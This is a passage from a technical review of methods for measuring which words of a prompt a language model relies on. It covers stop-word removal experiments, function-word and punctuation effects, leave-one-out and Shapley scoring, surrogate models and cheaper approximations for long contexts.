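| Stop words and punctuation | 35.1 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
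| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 31.2 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so Llama 3 lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing when the stop words were missing. Razzhigaev and colleagues emphasized the last row because they had told GPT-4o to remove words only where this kept the meaning the same. But on BABILong, GPT-4o's removals hurt Mistral slightly more than removing every stop word and punctuation mark did. The same happened with a third model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B (30.8% against 32.2%). Removing less shouldn't do more damage, so GPT-4o may have made other changes while copying the long texts.

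A larger problem is that stop words are so common. They make up about half of the text in the personal narratives that *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) analyses, and removing half of the words would probably lower accuracy whichever words were removed.

Hicke and Mimno (2025) included the missing control in *Looking for the Inner Music*. They trained models to name the author or genre of 20-to-50-word passages from novels, then tested them on novels held back from training. Masking the stop words was one of the two most damaging changes they tried, but masking an equal number of random words was worse, by about 8 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 0.5 for Flan-T5 XL. Some of the random words were presumably stop words too, so masking only content words might show a larger gap.

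They also masked one kind of stop word at a time, such as pronouns or prepositions. For authorship, accuracy depended almost entirely on how many words each kind contained (correlation stronger than −0.9). There were exceptions for genre, where masking pronouns lowered Flan-T5's performance more than expected from their number. The 8-point gap for Llama 3 may be partly due to memorisation. The model could already name the author for a third of the passages before any training on the task, and unusual words are probably the most useful for recognising a passage.

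Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, used the same kind of control with next-token prediction. They measured the probability the model assigned to a content word in a Wikipedia text, then replaced all articles, prepositions or punctuation marks within a certain distance before it with line breaks. They compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random content tokens. The table shows at how many of the tested distances replacing the function tokens had the larger effect.

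| Replaced | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

That is 41 of 186 comparisons, or 22%. Only the prepositions in OPT stand out, and their 16 of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks because every longer stretch of text includes the shorter ones. Dangal and Shakya also warn that effects differed by up to a factor of two between repeated runs and that a line break is not a neutral substitute.

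So when the numbers are equal, function words usually matter less than other words. This agrees with the high share of nouns among the significant words in the ZIP experiments. But function words aren't dispensable as a class. *DiffuMask* (2026) describes a model trained to shorten prompts by dropping tokens. In a small sample of prompts, the model dropped each class of word roughly in proportion to how common the class was. If function words were mostly padding, the model should have dropped them at a higher rate than other words.

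### Structure that the other words can't supply

Some function words decide what a sentence means. *Charting trajectories of human thought* gives an example in which Cinderella either looks for a slipper hidden in the castle or looks at a slipper hidden by it. Without stop words, both sentences become "Cinderella looked slipper hidden castle". A model needs "in" or "by" to answer a question about where the slipper is, so high scores for these words would be correct.

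Even "a" and "the" can differ in importance. In *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini, on 500 short and 500 long question-answering prompts. They deleted every occurrence of one common word at a time. Deleting "the" had almost no effect, while deleting "a" lowered performance. Deleting a word did more damage in long prompts than in short ones.

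Zhang and colleagues speculate that models use uninformative words such as "a" to hold intermediate results, but then deleting "the" should hurt as well. If the harm came from shifted token positions or from removing words in general, deleting "the" should normally hurt more, because it is more common in English and deleting it leaves more gaps and moves more tokens. A simpler explanation is that "a" affects meaning more often than it seems to. Deleting it turns "a few errors" into "few errors" and "a little time" into "little time", which nearly reverses the meaning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but restoring "a" only in such phrases would be an easy check.

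To test the role of structure more directly, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (January 2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on several versions of Wikipedia. One version was ordinary English. In another, function words stayed in their usual places but were chosen at random, which produced text like "by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden". In a third, each function word depended only on the word after it. Each model was then tested on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability.

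After training, Yang and colleagues removed the function words from the test sentences. The models trained on ordinary English lost the most accuracy, and the two kinds of model for which function words had never been a reliable guide to structure lost the least. This difference suggests that the models trained on ordinary English had learned to use function words as signs of structure. Deletion would have hurt all the models about equally if it did damage only by shortening sentences and bringing the remaining words closer together. It still hurt every model significantly, so some of the damage may not depend on what a model had learned about function words.

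These were small models tested on grammar, and none of them had to follow an instruction. Deleting all the function words at once is also much more drastic than deleting one.

### Position

Yang and colleagues compared deletion with a form of masking that blocks attention to and from every function word but leaves an empty token in its place. Deletion lowered accuracy more than masking, and they conclude that the models use the positions of function words.

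Position here could mean the rough outline of the sentence or the spacing of its tokens. Empty tokens preserve the outline by marking where function words stood, since these tend to be at the edges of phrases. They also preserve the spacing by keeping later tokens from moving up, which matters more here than when a single word is deleted. Deletion loses both, and the experiment can't show which loss matters more. The outline is a form of structure, so the result doesn't clearly favour position over structure.

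The result counts against stored context as the main cause. Masking blocked attention to and from the function words, so these models could neither store anything at a function word nor read anything from it. If storage explained most of the damage from deletion, masking should have done nearly as much. But the masking results varied between training runs. The largest average drop under masking came from models trained with ten invented forms of each function word, and that drop wasn't statistically significant.

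Position has a much clearer effect at the end of a prompt. In the token scores from *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, the final full stop was often the most important token in an ordinary prompt. In "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the full stop scored 14.80, compared with 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played". In a request to construct a web address for a book recommendation website, the full stop scored 4.00 and "Construct" scored 2.04.

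The paper attributes the full stop's high score to its place at the end, since the model predicts the next token from the last position. Grammar probably contributes too. After "in the grass" the sentence might continue with "and" or "until", but after the full stop a new sentence has to begin, so removing the full stop changes the first word of almost every continuation.

The score of a final full stop depends on how the software presents the prompt. Chat products normally add special markers after the user's text to signal the model's turn. The full stop is then no longer the last token, and the markers already show that the request has ended, so its score should be much lower. For prompts without these markers, a simple test is to add a neutral closing line and score the full stop again.

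### Context stored at function words and punctuation

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates every token's state, a list of numbers, using the states of the tokens before it. By the later layers, the state of "the" can contain a lot of information about the preceding text.

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how much. They took the states of a single token from all layers, combined them, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. If $e_i$ is the combined state of token $i$ and $w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it, the score is

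$$C_i=-\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i).$$

A low score means the earlier text is easy to reconstruct. Determiners (words such as "the" and "this") and punctuation marks had the lowest scores in every model tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models that read text in both directions. In the early layers, function words reveal much less than nouns about a document's topic, but by the later layers they reveal almost as much.

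This makes storage plausible, but it shows only that the information is present. A model might never read it from there, or might be able to get it just as easily from other tokens. Testing these possibilities requires changing the states and observing the effect.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" In one layer at a time, they set to zero either the states of the full stops and question mark or all the other states. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation states were both necessary and sufficient, meaning that accuracy collapsed when they were set to zero and stayed high when only they were kept. This was true of only 1 of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in a Gemma model.

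Even the GPT-2 result is partly an effect of position. In the model's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. The question mark is the last token of the prompt, and the model computes its answer at that position, so the necessary information has to be there in the last layers whatever the last token is.

Their experiment with full stops in the middle of a text avoids this problem. For example, one prompt began "Dave is nice." and another began "Ben is purple." They copied the state of the first full stop in the second prompt into the first prompt, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. DeepSeek's answers matched the copied fact about 60% of the time when the swap was in layer 4, and about 20% of the time in other layers. GPT-2's answers also matched most often for a swap in layer 4, while the swap hardly affected Gemma's. So some models store the content of a sentence at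 its full stop, at least briefly, but others don't seem to.

Dangal and Shakya increased the attention that GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B gave to function tokens by 16–24%, but the models' predictions didn't improve. This rules out the idea that the models were failing to use helpful information in those tokens. They may already have been using all the information they needed from them.

In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya added commas at likely clause boundaries, which made some predictions more accurate than adding random content words did. This only weakly supports storage, because a stray content word can mislead a model in ways a comma can't, and the content words were inserted at random positions.

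Some models do store context at small grammatical words, but there is little evidence that this explains the high score of any particular word in a prompt. One could test it for the "and" in the first example by replacing "and" with another function word that keeps the sentence grammatical, such as "or". The model could store context at "or" just as well, so if the prediction still changed, storage would be an unlikely reason for the high score of "and".

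### Asking the model whether a word matters

Jiang and colleagues scored words in two ways. They applied the first to the model's own reasoning, as in the example with "and". For each word the model had written, they deleted one earlier word at a time and compared the probabilities of the next token before and after. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

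$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. An earlier word counts as a pivot word if deleting it changes which token is most likely, and the word actually written is the most likely one either before or after the deletion.

Most words had little influence on a given prediction, but a few had a lot, including some far away, so the score did not fall smoothly with distance.

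Whether a word is a pivot depends on how close the top two candidates were in probability. "Complete" led "significant" by only about two percentage points, so a modest change was enough to reverse their order. A chain of 200 words also contains 19,900 pairs of a word and an earlier word. In some of these pairs, deleting the earlier word will reverse a close ranking even if no function word has a special role. The example shows that "and" can have an effect, but not that such effects are common or large.

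Jiang and colleagues tested two Qwen and two Gemma models on 100 questions from each of three datasets. For every pivot word, they asked the same model whether deleting that word would change the next word. Depending on the dataset, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31.3–79.7% of the pivot words, and the Gemma models for 10.7–46.4%.

The second is the fixed-response score, applied to the words of the prompt. For words that scored at least 0.1 nats per token, the models wrote that the answer didn't depend on the word in 9.1–68.0% of cases. This rate usually fell as influence rose. Qwen 3.5 4B wrote this about 68.0% of the 269 words that passed the threshold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At a threshold of 0.5 nats, the rate was 29.4%, although only 17 words were left.

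Jiang and colleagues conclude that models largely don't know which words steer their reasoning. The denial rates alone don't establish this, because they cover only words whose deletion had an effect. A model that always denied a word's influence would be right about most words in a text but would have a denial rate of 100%. To establish a lack of knowledge, one would have to show that models deny influence about as often for words that matter as for words that don't.

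Three of the paper's co-authors also checked 150 of the pivot words that Qwen 3.5 4B had labeled irrelevant, and agreed that 87% were superfluous to the reasoning. Only one person judged each word. Their agreement shows that these words look unimportant to people as well, but not whether the model was wrong to respond to them.

### Suppressing an influential word

It is tempting to read a high score for "and" as a fault in the model, and Jiang and colleagues tested whether removing such influences improves the answers. Their method relies on the key–value cache. When a model reads a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers for each token in every layer: a key, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, which is what they receive from it. The method has these steps:

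1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. The software deletes each word of the prompt in turn and computes its influence on that answer.
3. Starting with the most influential word, the model judges whether the answer depends on it, and stops at the first word it judges irrelevant.
4. The software sets the keys and values of that word to zero, and the model answers again.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depending on which word the software suppressed.

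| Word suppressed | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| Most influential | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| Most influential of those judged relevant | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| Most influential of those judged irrelevant | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Least influential of those judged irrelevant | 74.5 | 86.1 |

Suppressing the most influential word made the results much worse. Jiang and colleagues think this word is often a number or something else the calculation needs. A high score shows that the answer depends on the word, not that something is wrong, since the answer to a mathematics problem should depend on its numbers. To decide whether a dependence is a mistake, one has to judge separately what the word is for.

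Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 44.2% and 81.2% to the model's judgement of relevance, but their own figures suggest another cause. The most influential word in a problem is judged either relevant or irrelevant, so suppressing it should give the same answer as one of the two conditions that use the judgement. For Qwen, those conditions gave wrong answers to 28.3% and 18.8% of the problems. Suppressing the most influential word should then have given at most 47.1% wrong answers (the sum of the two), but it gave 55.8%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a maximum of 30.2%, and the actual figure was 32.1%.

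The conditions must therefore have chosen from different sets of words. Jiang and colleagues mention that they excluded numbers from the candidates in other experiments. If they also did this here whenever they used the judgement, much of the gap comes from a simple rule against suppressing numbers.

The gain from 72.3% to 81.2% also needs some caution. Suppressing the least influential irrelevant word already raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.2 points, so part of the gain may come simply from disturbing the prompt. The gain was 5.5 points when the models answered at a temperature of 1 instead of 0. The average gain over five datasets was also smaller, at 3.9 points for Qwen 3.5 4B and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for the three larger models.

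The suppressed words were mostly connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations, along with words from the instructions that accompanied each question. "Sentences" was among the most frequent instruction words, and "concise" and "short" also occurred, which suggests that the instructions asked for brief answers. Suppressing "concise" may have let the model reason at greater length, which often helps with arithmetic. In that case the word had its intended effect, and the problem was that the prompt asked for brevity. Negations are even less convincing examples of irrelevant words, since removing "not" can reverse a request.

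Function words can hurt accuracy in one model and help it in another. Suppressing every preposition and common connective on a fixed list raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 75.8% for Qwen 3.5 4B but lowered it from 91.6% to 86.8% for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four models.

Jiang and colleagues point out that they used a leading question to judge prompt words. It included the advice that words such as "the", "a" and "and" are almost always filler, and that numbers almost always matter. This must have raised the share of function words that the models labeled irrelevant. GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model gave slightly better results as judges for Qwen, but they answered the same leading question, and nobody has tried a neutral one. The question about pivot words in the reasoning didn't contain this advice.

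They also caution that setting a word's keys and values to zero differs from deleting it. The attention a token receives is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ measures how well its key matches a later token's query. A key of zero gives $s=0$ and $e^{s}=1$, so the word still receives some attention, but its zero value contributes nothing. Later words in the prompt may also have absorbed information from it before the software cleared its entries. An improvement after suppression therefore doesn't prove that the word was irrelevant.

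Suppression leaves every token in place, so comparing it with deletion provides another test of whether position explains the high scores. Jiang and colleagues repeated the search for influential words on GSM8K using suppression instead of deletion. Both methods selected the same word for 90.3% of the problems with Qwen 3.5 4B and 92.0% with Gemma 3 12B. If high scores came mainly from later tokens moving up, the two methods should have disagreed much more often.

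## Words that act together, and the cost of testing them

Leave-one-out importance measures what a word adds when all the other words are present. It is misleading when two words have the same effect, or when neither has any effect without the other.

Suppose a system prompt contains the instructions "Be brief. Keep it short." Replies run to 200 words with neither instruction and to 80 words with either or both. Deleting only one instruction doesn't change the length, because the other still keeps replies to 80 words, so each gets a leave-one-out importance of zero. Someone who deleted both because of those scores would get 200-word replies.

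Suppose a cooking assistant's system prompt contains the instruction "Include recipes". Answers are 400 words long when both words are present and 100 when either is missing, because the remaining word has no effect on its own. Each word gets an importance of 300, so the two scores add up to twice the effect of the whole instruction.

Overlap is probably the more common problem, since people who write prompts often repeat what matters most to them. It would also explain why the "long story" suffix had a larger effect as a whole than any of its words did. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives figures for longer texts, from tests of models on multiple-choice questions that came with six supporting passages. With only the passage that one method ranked first, the largest model, Qwen3 32B, kept 57% of the accuracy it had gained from all six. When only that passage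 was removed, the model lost just 7% of the gain, presumably because the other five supplied much of the same information.

The parts can also be whole agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of three language-model agents whose work overlapped. The agents' reference scores were 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out scored them 0, 8 and 0.

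### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. The Shapley value of a part of a prompt is that part's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts.

The instructions "Be brief." and "Keep it short." can be added to a prompt in either order. Whichever is added first shortens the replies by 120 words, and the second has no further effect. Averaged over both orders, each instruction shortens the replies by 60 words. With "Include recipes", whichever word is added first has no effect and the second lengthens the replies by 300 words, so each word's average effect is an increase of 150.

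For any number of parts, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ the average text score when the prompt contains only the parts in $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$.

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) lists four properties that only this formula combines. The values add up to the total effect. Two parts that always contribute equally get equal values, and a part that never contributes gets zero. If someone adds two text scores together, each part's value for the combined score is the sum of its values for the two scores.

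Chen and Guo's example uses FinBERT, a model that scores the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company's "strong earnings" scored 0.94, and a neutral sentence about its "financial statement" scored −0.04. They built every mixture of the two sentences and averaged the differences in score. This gave "strong" 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the phrase "for this quarter" −0.02, which add up to the 0.98 gap between the two original scores. So the values depend on the neutral sentence as well as the original, just as the importance of flat D's size depended on what replaced it.

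Equal sharing hides how the parts work together. The table adds a case in which two instructions each shorten replies by 60 words independently.

| Case | Neither part | First only | Second only | Both | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap ("Be brief. Keep it short.") | 200 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | −60 |
| Independent effects | 200 | 140 | 140 | 80 | −60 | −60 |
| Joint effect ("Include recipes") | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 300 | 150 |

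The first two cases have the same Shapley values, although deleting one instruction is harmless in the first and adds 60 words in the second. Someone editing a prompt would want to know that. Reporting both scores solves the problem for two parts, $A$ and $B$, because the gap between them is half the interaction:

$$\text{LOO}_A-\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)\big].$$

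Repetition also lowers the Shapley value of each copy. If the prompt made the same request for brevity five times, each copy would be credited with a reduction of only 24 words, so the rule the prompt's writer cared about most could rank below a minor one.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, make the opposite choice. Their score, RISE, measures what each part of the context reveals about the output that the other parts don't, then divides this amount by its sum over all parts. They want repetition to earn no credit, partly because an attacker could repeat a malicious instruction to make it look influential.

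The RISE paper's explanation of the idea doesn't quite match its formula. In its example, someone asks for directions to a café, and A and B both say to turn left. The paper argues that A should get the credit and B almost none, but the formula gives exact duplicates zero each, as the paper itself proves. The paper also states that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged. That can't hold if the added text is a copy, because the original's score then falls to zero. For "Be brief. Keep it short.", RISE misses the importance of the repeated instruction, just as leave-one-out does.

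When instructions obviously overlap, treating them as one part is simpler. Deleting both sentences together gives the correct effect of 120 words.

### The number of prompts

An exact Shapley value requires a result for every combination of parts, which means 4 results for two parts and 1,048,576 for 20. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the parts. Each order of 20 parts requires up to 19 new prompts, in addition to the full prompt and the empty one.

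| Method | Prompts for 20 parts | Parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 21 | 1 |
| One at a time, plus every pair | 211 | 1 or 2 |
| Surrogate model, 5 to 10 runs per part | 100–200 | Depends on the design |
| Shapley value, 100 random orders | Up to 1,902 | About half on average |
| Shapley value, exact | 1,048,576 | About half on average |

If the text score requires new answers, each of these prompts needs several. At 40 answers per prompt, testing every pair takes 8,440 answers. Testing pairs reveals the problem in both opening examples, but it would miss a request that the prompt makes three times.

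The Shapley value also makes the removal problem worse. Its average gives equal weight to every number of missing parts, so a typical comparison in a 20-word prompt lacks about half of the other words. Half of "Do not mention prices unless asked" might be "Do prices asked" or "not mention unless". Pham and colleagues found that removing this many words lowered accuracy far more than deleting a single one. The formula guarantees a fair division of the measured effects, but it doesn't make the model's response to "Do prices asked" meaningful. Using sentences rather than words as the parts reduces both problems, since there are fewer combinations and each consists of complete sentences.

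*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids both the sampling and the broken prompts by computing Shapley values for a simpler model. For each word of an answer, the method finds the places in the context where the preceding text is most similar to the text before that word. The tokens that follow in those places vote for or against the word that the language model wrote. A context token gets credit if adding it swings the vote towards that word. Shapley values for this kind of vote can be computed exactly in time proportional to the square of the context's length, rather than in exponential time. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy 11–23% higher than that of earlier methods at finding the source of particular words.

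But these scores describe the vote, because the language model never runs on a shortened prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared TokenShapley with an approximation of leave-one-out on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The test removed the part that each method ranked first and measured how much less probable Llama 3 8B's answer became. The drop was 0.88 for TokenShapley and 23.29 for the approximation. This gap is large enough to suggest that the vote is a poor guide to what the language model relies on in these questions, even though a test based on removal favours leave-one-out.

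### Fitting a surrogate to random removals

The linear formula that LIME fits to the results of random removals is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model near one prompt. If $z_i$ is 1 when part $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, the formula is

$$\hat v(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

and the weight $w_i$ serves as the importance of part $i$. ContextCite works the same way but favours formulas with few nonzero weights.

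Fitting the formula to the four versions of "Be brief. Keep it short." gives $w_0=170$ and a weight of −60 for each instruction. These weights equal the Shapley values, as they always do for two parts when every combination counts equally, though the two may differ when there are more parts. The formula predicts 170 words with neither instruction, 110 with one and 50 with both. Every prediction is off by 30 words because a sum of separate effects can't represent overlap. A poor fit is therefore a warning that some parts interact or that the answers are noisy.

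Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted LIME for language models. LIME usually uses thousands of runs in total, while their version, C-LIME, uses 5 or 10 per part and removes only a few parts at a time. On news summaries, with the same parts and the same number of runs, C-LIME was clearly better than the Captum library's version of LIME at finding the parts whose removal changed the output most. This supports staying close to the original text.

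However, runs that drop only a few parts rarely drop two overlapping parts together. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, so 200 runs that each drop two random parts would drop a given pair only about once. If a prompt had two equivalent instructions, the weights of both would then depend heavily on a single run.

### Searching for a set of words

In *JoPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) look for the group of words whose joint removal has the largest effect, instead of scoring each word separately. They had presented the method earlier as *XPrompt* (2024). Their example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If only "doctor" is removed, "patient" still implies a doctor, and vice versa. According to the paper, removing one word at a time would rank "his" first.

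If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the original answer and $x_{\setminus K}$ the prompt with the words in $K$ masked, they look for the set of $k$ words that maximises

$$p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{\setminus K}).$$

A 50-word prompt has 19,600 sets of three words, so they use a guided search:

1. The software computes a gradient, which estimates how strongly the answer's probability responds to each word, and masks the $k$ words with the largest values.
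2. It picks one masked word and one visible word at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swaps them.
3. If the original answer is now less probable, it keeps the swap. Otherwise it undoes it.
4. It repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times.

Chang and colleagues tested this on about 110 prompts from each of three datasets, masking three tokens per prompt. The table shows the average probability per token of the original answer after masking, as a fraction of its value before masking, so lower is better.

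| Tokens masked in Llama 2 7B | General instructions | News | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Top three, scored one at a time | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Three found by joint search | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The joint search did best on all three datasets, as expected, since it directly minimises the probability that the table reports. But the newly generated answers also shared less wording with the originals, which is more independent evidence. The large gap on news may be specific to Llama 2, because with Vicuna 7B the figures were 0.38 for scoring one token at a time and 0.32 for the joint search.

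The joint search reportedly took about 15 seconds per prompt, while Captum's one-at-a-time scoring took 20 to 30 minutes. Most of this difference probably comes from the implementation rather than the approaches themselves. Chang and colleagues explain that Captum rebuilt the output token by token, but scoring a fixed answer needs only one pass through the model for each token of the prompt.

A more basic weakness is that the search favors any set of words that makes the answer improbable when masked, even if the sentence no longer makes sense without them. Masking "Write", "story" and "about" might lower the probability more than masking "doctor" and "patient", because no clear request would remain. The search also doesn't score individual words, so if it returns "doctor", "patient" and "story", the user can't tell whether masking "story" alone would have been enough. The user must also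 choose $k$ in advance.

### From paragraphs to words

Long prompts need a method that requires fewer tests. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores large parts, such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again. If a user asked where Beyoncé was born and supplied a short biography, MExGen would first find the sentence that mentions Houston, then test the phrases within it and leave the other sentences whole.

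They evaluated the scores by removing the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measuring the area under the curve of the resulting change. They tested eight combinations of model and dataset, in summarisation and question answering. C-LIME and a restricted form of the Shapley value usually did best. Both beat PartitionSHAP, an existing method that gives every token in a span the same score, in seven of the eight cases.

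Plain leave-one-out, with the same coarse-to-fine procedure, came within about 10% of the best result in every case. For Llama 3 8B on question answering, it reached 54.9, compared with 57.0 for the restricted Shapley value and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. Choosing good parts therefore seems to matter more than the formula used to score them. Leave-one-out may have done well because overlap was rare in these texts, but the two more elaborate methods removed only a few parts at a time, so they could have missed some of the same overlaps.

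Asking the model to rank the parts itself took less computation but was less accurate. On one set of news articles, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 10.5, while the three removal methods scored between 12.3 and 12.7. On a second set, its rankings scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out.

Coarse-to-fine scoring can miss a repeated instruction. If a prompt states the same rule in two paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes little, so neither gets a high score and the software never tests the words of the rule. If both statements are in one paragraph, that paragraph scores high, but each sentence stating the rule scores zero.

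### Cheaper leave-one-out for long contexts

A context of 100 sentences requires 101 passes through the model. AttriBoT, the system that Liu and colleagues built, combines several ways to reduce this cost:

- Reusing stored results for the text before the removed sentence made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice, compared with a theoretical factor of two.
- Scoring paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the best ones works as in MExGen. With 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences, keeping two paragraphs cuts the computation to about an eighth, partly because the second round runs on a much shorter text.
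- A small stand-in from the same family needs less computation per pass. On HotpotQA, the correlation with the scores from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.94 for a stand-in with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.
- The small model can also just select candidates for the large model to score again. Keeping the small model's top ten sentences retained 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

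Together these measures made scoring more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out, while matching its rankings better than earlier methods did. At that speed, agreement with the sentences people had marked as important fell by only about 10%.

Scoring paragraphs before sentences assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues checked this on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97, which is good evidence that sentences within a paragraph seldom overlapped in that dataset. But system prompts often repeat themselves, which Wikipedia paragraphs like those in HotpotQA rarely do. Removing both sentences of "Be brief. Keep it short." changes the reply by 120 words, even though their separate scores add up to zero. The correlation also doesn't measure overlap between paragraphs.

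Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, go further and make the number of runs independent of the prompt's length. They give each token a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (absent) and acts on the attention the token receives. If $\phi(w)$ is the output score with the dials at $w$, the score without token $i$ is

$$\phi(e_i)=\phi(0)+\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}(0)+\frac12\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2}(0)+\dots,$$

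where $e_i$ turns dial $i$ to 1 and leaves the others at 0. One backward pass through the model gives the first derivative for every token at once. The method estimates the later terms from the way these derivatives change in random directions, and evaluates the few tokens with the largest expected errors directly.

It needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs to estimate every score with an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 215 times a constant that the theorem does not specify. This doesn't help with a prompt of 20 words, but it could eliminate nearly all the runs for one of 100,000 tokens. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

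The guarantee requires the later terms to shrink quickly, a condition called "stability" that limits how strongly tokens can interact. Experiments on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this but covered only a small retrieval task. The method also needs access to the model's internals. Like AttriBoT, it approximates leave-one-out, so even a perfect estimate would be zero for either of two equivalent instructions.

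### When the model already knows the answer

A sentence can also duplicate something the model learned in training, which remains when the sentence is deleted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, from July 2026, gives the example of a passage from the documentation of pandas, a software library, stating that a certain command works in version 1. A model that learned this in training will answer the same way without the passage, so the passage scores close to zero even though it supports the answer. An instruction such as "Answer in English" will likewise score zero for a question in English, because the model would use English anyway.

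To study this, the researchers controlled what the models had learned by training them further on one collection of passages and holding back another. They gave each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity three passages from each collection. They compared the scores before and after this training for Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, using four methods: AttriBoT, ContextCite, TokenShapley and TracLLM, which adapts leave-one-out scoring to long contexts.

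The scores from AttriBoT, ContextCite and TracLLM fell after training, as expected if the passages had become redundant. TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, because it compares internal representations instead of the answer's probability. The rankings before and after training agreed only weakly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The measure gives rank $d$ a weight of $1/2^d$. The top $d$ passages of two random rankings of six share $d/6$ of their members on average, so such rankings would score about 0.33. The lowest results in that range are practically at chance, so some of the rankings may have been unreliable even before the extra training. Training a copy of each model on unrelated text would show how much of the disagreement comes from the new knowledge.

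The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages a model had already learned. Their methods treated a relevant passage with a low score as one the model already knew. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Low scores have too many other causes. A passage may be irrelevant, another of the six may contain the same fact, or the model may have known the held-back material from its original training.

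They conclude that removal itself is the flaw, because every method they tested depends on the effect of taking text away. They hold that a passage that supports the answer should score high whether or not the model also knows its content. As with correlated columns, the right score depends on what it is used for. If the model already knows the content, a score of zero is correct for deciding whether to cut the passage, but misleading for finding a passage that a reader could check the answer against.

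Putting a false fact in the passage, as Abbas and colleagues did, can provide some of the missing information. The same test works for instructions. Replacing "Answer in English" with "Answer in French" shows whether the model follows the instruction, even though deleting it has no effect.

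## How importance scores are tested

Nobody knows in advance which words of a prompt a model relied on, so there are no correct importance scores to compare against. Some researchers write prompts with an obvious key word, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues did with "Say the word green". Others check the scores against some larger effect, as Hackmann and colleagues did with their suffixes. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead describes a setting in which no word or position carries information about the right answer. If a scoring method still gives certain words or positions higher scores there, the bias probably comes from the method. Most tests, however, involve altering the highest-scoring words in ordinary text and measuring how much worse the model does.

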